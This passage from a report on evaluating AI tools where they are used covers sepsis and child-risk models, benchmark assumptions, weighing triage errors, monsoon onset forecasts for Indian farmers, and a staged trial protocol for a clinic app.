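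Both work for Eticas, which carries out such audits, so they have an interest in the conclusion. Their count also seems to leave out much of the medical literature, such as the Indian test of Zeiss's eye software described earlier. Including such studies would raise the total but add few on the welfare and policing systems on the list, which hospitals and universities have less reason to study.

An unpublished audit by Eticas examined a model that a Latin American government uses to score 3.9 million children for their risk of harm. The outcome it predicts is entry into a program that separates children from their families, which happened to about 3 children in 1,000. The developers reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.94. This is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen child who entered the program than to one who did not, so 0.5 is no better than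 guessing and 1 is perfect. At the threshold for an alert, however, the model missed 27% of the children who entered the program.

The system flags the 5% of children with the highest scores. Out of 100,000 children, it would flag about 5,000, including 219 of the 300 who are separated from their families, or about one flagged child in 23. Many of the others may still need help, since children can suffer serious harm without being separated. But a caseworker who had heard only the figure of 0.94 would expect far more of the flagged children to be separated. Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, and the institutions that commissioned it never released it.

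### Is this a problem of poor countries?

The energy reports, the nudges and the artery operations were all American, so disappointing results in the field are not limited to poor countries. The best-known case in medical AI is also American. Epic, which supplies electronic records to many US hospitals, offers a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

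Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, but in Michigan the AUC was 0.63. The model raised an alert in 18% of all hospital stays, yet it missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. It flagged 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not already treated promptly with antibiotics, or 7% of all patients with sepsis.

Timing explains much of the gap. When the Michigan researchers included scores from the first three hours after sepsis began, the AUC rose to 0.80, close to Epic's own figures. By then doctors were often ordering tests and drugs, and the scores may have reflected their suspicions. Epic objected that hospitals need to tune the model before use, but a different threshold would have changed the number of alerts and missed cases, not the AUC.

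The sepsis model did much worse in Michigan than its developer had reported, even though Michigan has reliable power, complete digital records and plenty of specialists. A tool can therefore underperform without shortages, but shortages can make the consequences worse. A doctor in Michigan can notice sepsis without an alert, while a patient at one of Aravind's diabetes clinics has only the software's grade.

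### Are famous failures a biased sample?

Peru's laptop program attracted researchers and journalists because it was huge and expensive. A successful text-message reminder program gets less attention, so a list of famous cases will make failure look more common than it is. Heeks admitted that nobody knew the true failure rate. Journals that favour positive results create the opposite bias, although Vivalt, in *What do 600 papers on 20 types of interventions tell us*, found surprisingly little sign of it in studies of development programs, especially in randomized trials.

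The nudge units' records largely avoid both biases, because the teams kept the results of every trial they ran, and 87% of those trials had never appeared in a paper. On average, the nudges had a small but clearly positive effect, raising take-up by about 8% from its starting level at almost no cost per person. The energy reports reduced electricity use at all 111 sites, by between 0.5% and 2.6%. Effects probably shrink more often than they vanish, as the government's did in Kenya.

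That evidence comes from cheap, simple letters and emails, and it can't provide a failure rate for AI, but a random sample could. If auditors picked 30 of the 234 Latin American systems at random and found that 15 did not work as promised, the failure rate for all 234 would probably be between a third and two-thirds. This estimate would be rough, but it would not depend on which systems had made the news. The auditors would first have to find out which of the 234 are still running.

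## Designing an evaluation for the place of use

A team that tests a tool where people will use it can find many of the problems described above before launch. Testing Google's software for an ordinary week in a few Thai clinics, for example, would have shown how many eye photographs it rejected. Running the cheap tests first makes sense because they can rule out a bad tool before anyone pays for a trial.

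### The decision and the present alternative

The team should begin by writing down the decision the tool is meant to change, who makes it and what the options are. A goal like "support health workers" is too vague to test, but an evaluator can record whether the health worker on duty sends a feverish child to hospital, both with and without the tool.

The team then needs to know how well people make that decision now. If health workers with a printed chart already refer 80% of the children who need hospital care, a tool that refers 85% adds only five percentage points.

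The number of cases people can act on also limits how much of a system's output is useful. *Lessons from the frontier of AI in international development*, a blog post from Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO), describes ALICE, a Brazilian system that checks public purchasing. Its designers had it flag only as many cases as human auditors could act on. Similarly, if a district's ambulance can carry 20 patients a week and a triage tool refers 60, health workers still have to choose among the 60.

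The team should also state in advance what result would stop the project. Peru's ministry could hardly do this once it had set a date for its national laptop rollout.

### What a benchmark takes for granted

A benchmark score predicts performance in a clinic only if certain assumptions about the clinic hold. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) sorts these assumptions into two kinds. Task assumptions concern the conversation, such as whether patients describe their symptoms as fully as the doctors who wrote the test, and researchers can check them by collecting real messages. Outcome assumptions concern what happens after the model answers, such as whether the user follows the advice, and can't be checked from messages alone.

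Raman and colleagues applied this to the British experiment in which volunteers used chatbots to work out what might be wrong in a medical scenario. They started from the benchmark score and dropped one assumption at a time.

| What the test includes | Share correct | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor's full description in one message | 95% | |
| A volunteer's own description in one message | 83% | 12 points |
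| A conversation between volunteer and model | 64% | 19 points |
| The volunteer's final answer | 34% | 30 points |

A more realistic benchmark could have revealed the first 31 points of the loss, but the last 30 appeared only when people made the decision themselves. The 12-point and 19-point losses might change if the researchers dropped the assumptions in a different order. Raman and colleagues offer the split as an illustration, not a general rule.

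Raman and colleagues suggest that benchmark designers publish a "BenchmarkCard" stating who wrote the questions, whether each question contains all the necessary facts, whether the test allows follow-up messages, who makes the final decision and what the score measures. A buyer would then mark which of these conditions hold in the clinic. Nobody has yet tested whether the cards improve decisions. The sample card has no questions about electricity, signal, phones or language, although problems with these caused many of the losses described in earlier sections. A team could add such questions by working through Heeks's seven dimensions.

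### Four levels and three decisions

The most detailed guide to testing in stages is the playbook from the Agency Fund (a funder that also helps charities build AI tools), the Center for Global Development and IDinsight. It covers the model, product, user and impact levels described at the start. For each level, the Center for Global Development also sets a minimum that a small organisation should be able to manage.

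At the model level, an evaluation needs at least 30 to 50 realistic questions with ideal answers, expert review, and a pass mark agreed before launch. That is enough to find common faults, but not rare dangerous ones. If a model gives dangerous advice 2% of the time, there is a 36% chance (0.98^50) that none of its answers to 50 questions will contain any. With 150 questions, the chance falls to about 5%.

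At the product level, the minimum is to count how many people use the tool once and how many return, then test improvements on a random share of users. At the user level, the team picks the change in behaviour that matters most, checks it against evidence from outside the app, and tracks at least one early sign of harm. At the impact level, it compares users' outcomes with those of people who don't have the product, using one fixed version of the product or a few.

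The Center for Global Development's *Continuous Improvement Through Evaluation* follows FarmerChat, the farming adviser mentioned earlier, through these levels. Further training raised the model's recall on one test of crop advice from 0.26 to above 0.5. Removing a long registration form raised completed sign-ups by 21%, and waiving data charges in one partnership coincided with a 31% rise in queries. In a Kenyan survey, about seven in ten users said they had acted on the advice. This finding helped justify the cost of randomized trials, but it doesn't show that harvests improved.

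Usage figures can be hard to interpret. FarmerChat users who looked at illustrated stories had longer sessions, which might mean they were interested or confused.

J-PAL's *AI Evidence Playbook* (2026) is organised around the program instead of the product. It covers how the program is supposed to improve lives, whether anyone can realistically run it, and how to expand it. J-PAL recommends randomized evaluations to help with all three decisions, for instance by comparing an AI tool with an alternative that doesn't use AI. The playbook would be more useful than the four levels to a ministry choosing between a chatbot and more teaching assistants, but less useful to a developer whose users leave after one message.

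The two approaches are compatible. J-PAL helped write the first version of the four levels, and *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector*, also from J-PAL, advises funders not to demand impact evaluations too early. IDinsight's *Bringing implementation science to AI* proposed filling a gap in the early framework with process evaluations. These check whether the right people are doing the right things at the right time, for example whether lab assistants turn up and supervisors read the reports. The 2026 playbook includes them at every level.

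### Choosing a design

In a silent run, the tool works on real cases and stores its answers without showing them to anyone. Penda's comparison group was a silent run, because the software recorded red alerts that the clinicians never saw. A silent run exposes the tool to real notes, dark photographs and dropped connections without its mistakes affecting care. But people may enter information differently once they know the software will comment on it, as Penda's clinicians did when they wrote longer notes.

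To measure an effect on care, the team has to show the advice to some people and compare them with others. It can draw lots among workers or among whole sites. Colleagues at the same site talk and may pass on what the tool taught them, which makes the two groups more alike and the tool seem less useful. Drawing lots among sites largely avoids this but requires more patients, because of the clustering described earlier. The number needed rises by a factor of:

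1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of patients per worker or site, and r measures how alike the results are for patients with the same worker or site. If r is 0.01, a trial with 100 patients per worker needs about twice as many patients as one that randomizes individual patients, and a trial with 500 per site needs about six times as many.

In a staggered rollout, every site eventually gets the tool and a lottery decides the order. This design suits a government that can't train everyone at once. Evaluators should compare early and late sites in the same month, because fever and farm income change with the season. They should also stagger every important rule change. Jharkhand did not do this when it began deducting unsold grain from ration shops' deliveries.

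| Design | What it can show | What it can't show | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent run | Accuracy on real inputs, missing data, lost connections | Whether staff act on the advice | About 170 hours for two experts to read 500 records |
| Lottery among workers | Changes in decisions and, with enough patients, in health | Effects that spread between colleagues | About 1,700 hours to phone 10,000 patients twice |
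| Lottery among sites | The effect of the whole service | Small effects, unless there are many sites | The same calls, usually to several times as many patients |
| Staggered rollout | Effects while some sites are still waiting | Long-term effects, once all sites have the tool | Low if existing records measure the outcome |
| Sampling after launch | Whether accuracy has fallen | Whether people are better off than without the tool | About 33 hours a month for two experts to read 100 records |

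These rough figures assume ten minutes per record and five minutes per call. Software is a small part of the cost. At Penda's $0.04 per visit, a silent run of 5,000 visits would cost $200 in model fees.

Sampling after launch should include cases that the tool cleared, as Aravind's audit did. A cautious team will also add users in stages. Microsoft uses the first few thousand samples to check that a generative AI feature works as expected, not to decide whether to keep it.

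Some governments cannot or will not use a lottery. Frontier Economics' *Guidance on the impact evaluation of AI interventions* (2024), written for the British government, recommends considering other comparisons in such cases. If a ministry gives a tool to every school with more than 300 pupils, for example, evaluators can compare schools just above the cutoff with schools just below it. They will learn little from this about very small or very large schools.

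### When some errors cost more than others

A team comparing several models also has to decide how bad each kind of mistake is. *IyawoBench v2.0* (Gabriel and Olawuyi, 2026) tested three models on 200 written fever cases built from the statistics of 1,200 real visits to 19 Nigerian health centres. For each case, the model had to choose whether to treat the patient at the health centre, refer them the same day or refer them immediately.

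All three models had perfect scores on the benchmark's earlier safety measure because none advised keeping an emergency patient at the health centre. But the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, recommended same-day rather than immediate referral for 77 of the 100 emergencies, a delay that could be fatal for a child with meningitis.

Gabriel and Olawuyi then assigned each mistake a penalty and reported a different winner in each of three scenarios. In the scenario where missing an emergency carried the highest penalty, a rule that refers every patient immediately beat all three models. But the result for their "balanced" scenario seems to be wrong. They name Llama 3.3 70B as the winner, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 comes out ahead using their own counts and penalties.

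Their error rates can still show how the choice depends on the penalty for each type of error. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 feverish patients, 20 need hospital immediately, 180 need it the same day and 800 can stay at the health centre. Each unnecessary escalation (a referral that wasn't needed, or an immediate one when the same day would do) carries a penalty of 1 unit.

| | Sonnet 4.6 | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
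|---|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary escalations | 533 | 282 | 40 |
| Missed same-day referrals | 12 | 63 | 87 |
| Delayed emergencies | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Total cost if a missed referral costs 10 and a delayed emergency 50 | **653** | 912 | 1,660 |
| Total cost if they cost 3 and 50 | 569 | **471** | 1,051 |
| Total cost if they cost 3 and 8 | 569 | 471 | **421** |

Each model does best under one of the three sets of error weights. The last set is hard to defend because it treats a delayed emergency as only eight times as bad as an unnecessary escalation, but writing the number down lets a doctor or a parent object to it. The ranking also depends on the mix of patients. Half of the benchmark's cases are emergencies, and with that mix Sonnet 4.6 would do best under all three sets.

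Newer models may make fewer of these errors, but buyers will still have to weigh them. The test also relies on written cases that supply the patient's temperature, blood pressure, oxygen level and malaria result. A health centre without an oximeter can't measure oxygen, and a tired worker may not count the child's breaths. Gabriel and Olawuyi, who work for a company that runs a triage platform in Nigeria, say their costs are illustrative and need adjusting for each health system.

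### Monsoon forecasts built around planting

Researchers at the University of Chicago, with colleagues in India and elsewhere, designed one of the most thorough tests of this kind around a farmer's decision about when to plant. Many Indian farmers depend on a single rainy season of about four months, and their crops may fail if they plant after the first showers and a long dry spell follows. The national forecast gave a date for the monsoon's arrival in Kerala, in the far south, which is a poor guide to its arrival elsewhere. Farmers otherwise relied on past experience and word of mouth, according to the Human-Centered Weather Forecasts Initiative (2025).

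#### Scoring what farmers need

AI weather models are usually compared on measures such as air pressure high in the atmosphere. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues, 2026) scores six of them on how well they predict the local start of continuous rain. It defines this onset as the first five-day wet spell as heavy as a typical one in that area, ignoring any before the monsoon's usual arrival in Kerala. It measures the average error in days and also counts missed onsets and false alarms, because a false alarm can lead a farmer to plant too early.

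The researchers started each forecast on a fixed date, as a live service would. A test that starts every forecast shortly before a known onset gives a model little chance to raise a false alarm. Because each year has only one onset to test against, they also ran the models on weather from 1965 to 1978, which predates most of the training data.

In central India, most models were about two days more accurate than the historical average date when forecasting up to 15 days ahead, but generally no better at 16 to 30 days. The team also considered practical matters when choosing models for live use, ruling out one because its code was not public and another because it took too long to run on past years.

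#### A harder baseline

The historical average is too easy a baseline for monsoon forecasts to beat. Late in June, a farmer who has seen no steady rain knows that the monsoon hasn't arrived, while the historical average may imply that it probably has. In *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026) therefore built a baseline that excludes onset dates that have already passed. In one region with no onset by 26 June, the historical average gave a 9% chance of onset in the following week, and the new baseline gave 42%.

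Compared with this baseline, the AI models alone were not good enough for forecasts to be sent out more than a week ahead. A blend of two AI models and the baseline was better than either the models or the baseline alone for up to four weeks ahead. In tests on the years 2000 to 2024, the blend's probabilities for the first week were about 15% more accurate than the baseline's, by a standard measure of squared error. The gains were smaller on older weather data.

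The forecasts give probabilities because some farmers would lose more than others in a dry spell. Suppose one farmer earns an extra 2,000 rupees by planting early if the rain continues, but loses 5,000 if it stops. On average, planting early pays only if the chance of a dry spell is below 29% (2,000 / 7,000). A neighbour with irrigation, who would lose only 2,000, can accept a chance of up to 50%. If the forecast chance is 40%, the first farmer should wait and the neighbour should plant, so a single instruction to both would be wrong for one of them.

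#### The 2025 rollout

In May and June 2025, India's agriculture ministry sent the forecasts by text message to about 38 million farmers in 13 states, according to PxD's *Monsoon onset forecast dissemination to farmers in India Kharif 2025*. The monsoon reached the mainland eight days early, on 24 May, then stopped moving north for more than two weeks, a pause the forecasts had predicted.

The forecasts came too late for some farmers, though. The ministry sent them for 28 areas, and in seven of these the rains had started, by the researchers' definition, before the first message went out. In five others, one message arrived one to three days after the start. Aitken and colleagues left the late forecasts out of the accuracy scores, which is reasonable for judging the model, but an evaluation of the service should count them as failures of availability, the first stage in the chain of conditions.

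#### Did farmers act on the forecasts?

The main evidence that farmers respond to onset forecasts is an earlier randomized trial in the state of Telangana. PxD's *Scaling farmers’ access to accurate, timely, and relevant weather forecasts* reports that farmers who learned the season would be shorter than they expected planted less land. IANS's *Agriculture to health, India reaps AI gains* (2026) cites a World Bank report that some farmers in Telangana raised their spending by as much as a third and others saved up to $560. Both figures are maximums rather than averages, and the trial tested a forecast that predates the 2025 blend.

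Aitken and colleagues argue that evaluators should look for changed decisions instead of higher yields or profits. A cautious farmer who hears that a dry spell is likely may buy hardy seed with a lower yield. If the rain is good, the farmer will earn less than the neighbours, even though the forecast helped the farmer avoid a serious risk. One season can't show how often that protection will help.

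The argument depends on farmers understanding the message and on the probabilities being right. Researchers can check the probabilities against rain gauges. The argument doesn't extend to chatbot advice in general, because the weaker business owners in Kenya also changed what they did after talking to an AI adviser, and their profits fell.

In PxD's *Pioneering AI-powered weather forecasting for 38 million Indian farmers*, Michael Kremer, an economist who worked on the project, says the forecasts probably earn farmers more than $100 for each dollar the government spends. This figure is a projection, and Aitken and colleagues scored the 2025 forecasts against rainfall, not against what farmers planted. The ministry intends to keep improving the program. In a later season, it could measure how farmers respond to the forecasts by sending the first message a week earlier to a random half of districts.

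### Trials that finish after the model has gone

By the time a trial's results come out, the model it tested may no longer be on sale. The Center for Global Development's *AI RCTs Are Booming* (2026) examined 741 registered trials involving AI and found an average planned length of 11.3 months, long enough for more than three generations of leading models. Publication adds to the delay. AI trials are on course to make up one in five trials in two large economics registries in 2026, and much of their evidence could be out of date when it appears.

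How well results from an older model apply to a newer one depends on where the deployment was weak. At Penda, most of the benefit was lost after the model had answered, so the trial's evidence on how clinicians respond is still useful. The crop-disease apps often gave wrong answers or none, so a test of last year's model is much weaker evidence about this year's.

Evaluators can therefore answer the objection by testing the workflow and treating the model as a replaceable part. The trial measures whether alerts, coaching and follow-up calls improve care, and the team records which model version produced each answer. This works as long as new models do the same job better. But a model that lets farmers speak instead of type may bring in different users and need a new trial.

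Teams can also store the questions and photographs from a trial, with the agreed answers, and run each new version of the model on them. At Penda's prices, 1,000 cases would cost about $40. Rerunning the cases quickly shows whether an update has introduced errors, but it works less well for conversations, because users wrote their second message in reply to the old model's first response, and a new model might have produced a different one.

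In an adaptive trial, researchers compare several versions at once and move more users to those that do better. Fewer people may then get a poor version, but the method needs results within days or weeks. A team can count a chatbot's correct answers weekly, but can measure its effect on farmers' harvests only once or twice a year. The team should keep a fixed share of users on the original version throughout, or it may mistake a change in the season for an improvement in the software.

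IDinsight's *Adapting evaluation strategies in the era of generative AI* proposes starting with a full impact evaluation, then quickly comparing new versions on short-term measures, and repeating the full evaluation once the product has changed enough. The playbook suggests combining several short-term measures into an index that predicts the final outcome, but the prediction may fail for a new version. At Penda, for example, better-rated notes did not bring a significant change in recovery.

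Shorter trials help too, and the Center for Global Development praises the eight-week trial of Gemini in Sierra Leone. It also recommends a third group that gets a version the government could afford, such as a cheaper model on ordinary phones. That group's results will probably stay relevant longer because they reflect the limits a national program would face.

New models also reach the comparison group. If 30% of the pupils without a tutoring app start using a free chatbot that works just as well, an effect of 0.20 SD will appear as 0.14 SD. The smaller figure understates the effect of the lessons, which is a problem for a developer who wants to know whether they work, but a ministry deciding whether to buy the app should use it because pupils would have the free chatbot anyway.

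### Who pays and who bears the risk

AI has made new products cheap to build, so a trial can cost more than the tool it tests. It is more useful to compare the trial's cost with the spending it will guide. At $25 a pupil, a tutoring program for 266,000 pupils costs about $6.7 million a year. A $500,000 trial would cost less than 8% of one year's budget, and could save the rest if the program didn't work.

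Participants in a field test usually have less money than the people who run it, and the worst-off may be the ones who lose, as in the Kenyan business trial. A team can limit such losses by suggesting that a farmer try new advice on a tenth of the land. If the advice ruins 40% of the crop there, the farm loses 4% of its total crop. The team can also pay participants' data charges and set aside money for people its advice harms.

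During a silent run, the software may detect an emergency that the health worker has missed. Keeping its answer hidden would protect the experiment but put the patient at risk. The team should decide before the run starts who will see urgent alerts, and count those cases separately.

The Center for Global Development's *The London Convening* reports that experts who met to draft the playbook wanted to allow experiments while risks are still poorly understood, with strict safeguards once harm appears. That is sensible for a chatbot that helps people write job applications, but too permissive for medicine, where the first sign of harm may be a death.

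FCDO adds that ethical choices often look like technical ones. For example, dropping a local language to meet a deadline determines who can use the tool. FCDO advises teams to record such choices and their reasons so that later teams can learn from them.

### A protocol for an imagined clinic tool

Suppose a health ministry is considering a phone app for 40 rural health centres. A health worker enters a feverish child's symptoms, and the app recommends treatment at the centre, same-day referral or immediate referral. Workers now use a printed chart. The ministry will expand the app's use only if it raises the share of children needing hospital care who reach a hospital within 24 hours by at least five percentage points.

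| Stage | What the team does | When it moves on |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions (2 weeks) | Watches 200 visits and lists missing equipment, languages and interruptions | Workers can supply every fact the app needs in 90% of visits |
| Stored cases (2 weeks) | Runs the app on 300 cases written from those visits, some with facts missing | The app keeps no emergency at the centre, and total error costs are lower than with the chart |
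| Silent run (6 weeks) | Hides the app's answers at 10 centres while a visiting doctor examines 400 of the children | The app completes 95% of visits and agrees with the doctor more often than the worker does |
| Supervised use (4 weeks) | Shows the answers at 4 centres, with a nurse on call | Workers finish in the time they have, and reviewers find no serious harm |
| Trial (6 months) | Gives the app to 20 of the 40 centres by lottery | The ministry's five-point target is met, with an interval that excludes zero |

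The visiting doctor examines the children because a written record can't show symptoms that nobody asked about, and treats any emergency at once. Before the trial, a statistician should check whether 40 centres are enough to detect a five-point change. If they are not, the ministry needs more centres or a longer trial.

The main outcome is the share of children needing hospital care who arrive at hospital within 24 hours. To identify these children in both groups, a doctor who doesn't know which centres have the app examines a random sample of feverish children at all 40. The team also records how often workers follow the advice, how long visits take, and what families spend on unnecessary journeys. It counts deaths and hospital stays over 14 days as a safety check, although there will probably be too few to compare reliably.

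The team names four subgroup comparisons in advance: babies and older children, families who speak the main language and those who don't, centres near a hospital and those far from one, and centres that supervisors rated strong or weak before the lottery. With 40 centres, these comparisons can reveal a large problem but not a small difference.

Staff test the connection using the oldest phone at each centre and turn off the signal halfway through a visit. They repeat the test during a power cut and in heavy rain. The team counts every visit in which a worker opens the app, including those that never produce an answer. It reports the slowest 5% of response times as well as the average, because one long wait can hold up a whole queue.

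**Stopping rule.** Each week, two doctors review 50 randomly chosen children whom the app said to treat at the centre. If two or more of the 50 needed immediate referral, the team turns the app off everywhere until it finds the cause. If the app makes this mistake for 5% of such children, the rule has a 72% chance of stopping it in the first week and a 92% chance within two weeks.

If the true rate is only 0.5%, the rule has a 2.6% chance of stopping the app in any one week, and about a 50% chance of stopping it at least once in a 26-week trial. The ministry may accept this risk of a false alarm because a pause lasts only a few days, while a child can die if an emergency is missed. Use of the app also stops the same day if the doctors link a death to its advice. Every centre keeps its printed charts, and workers practise with them each month so that they can switch back immediately.
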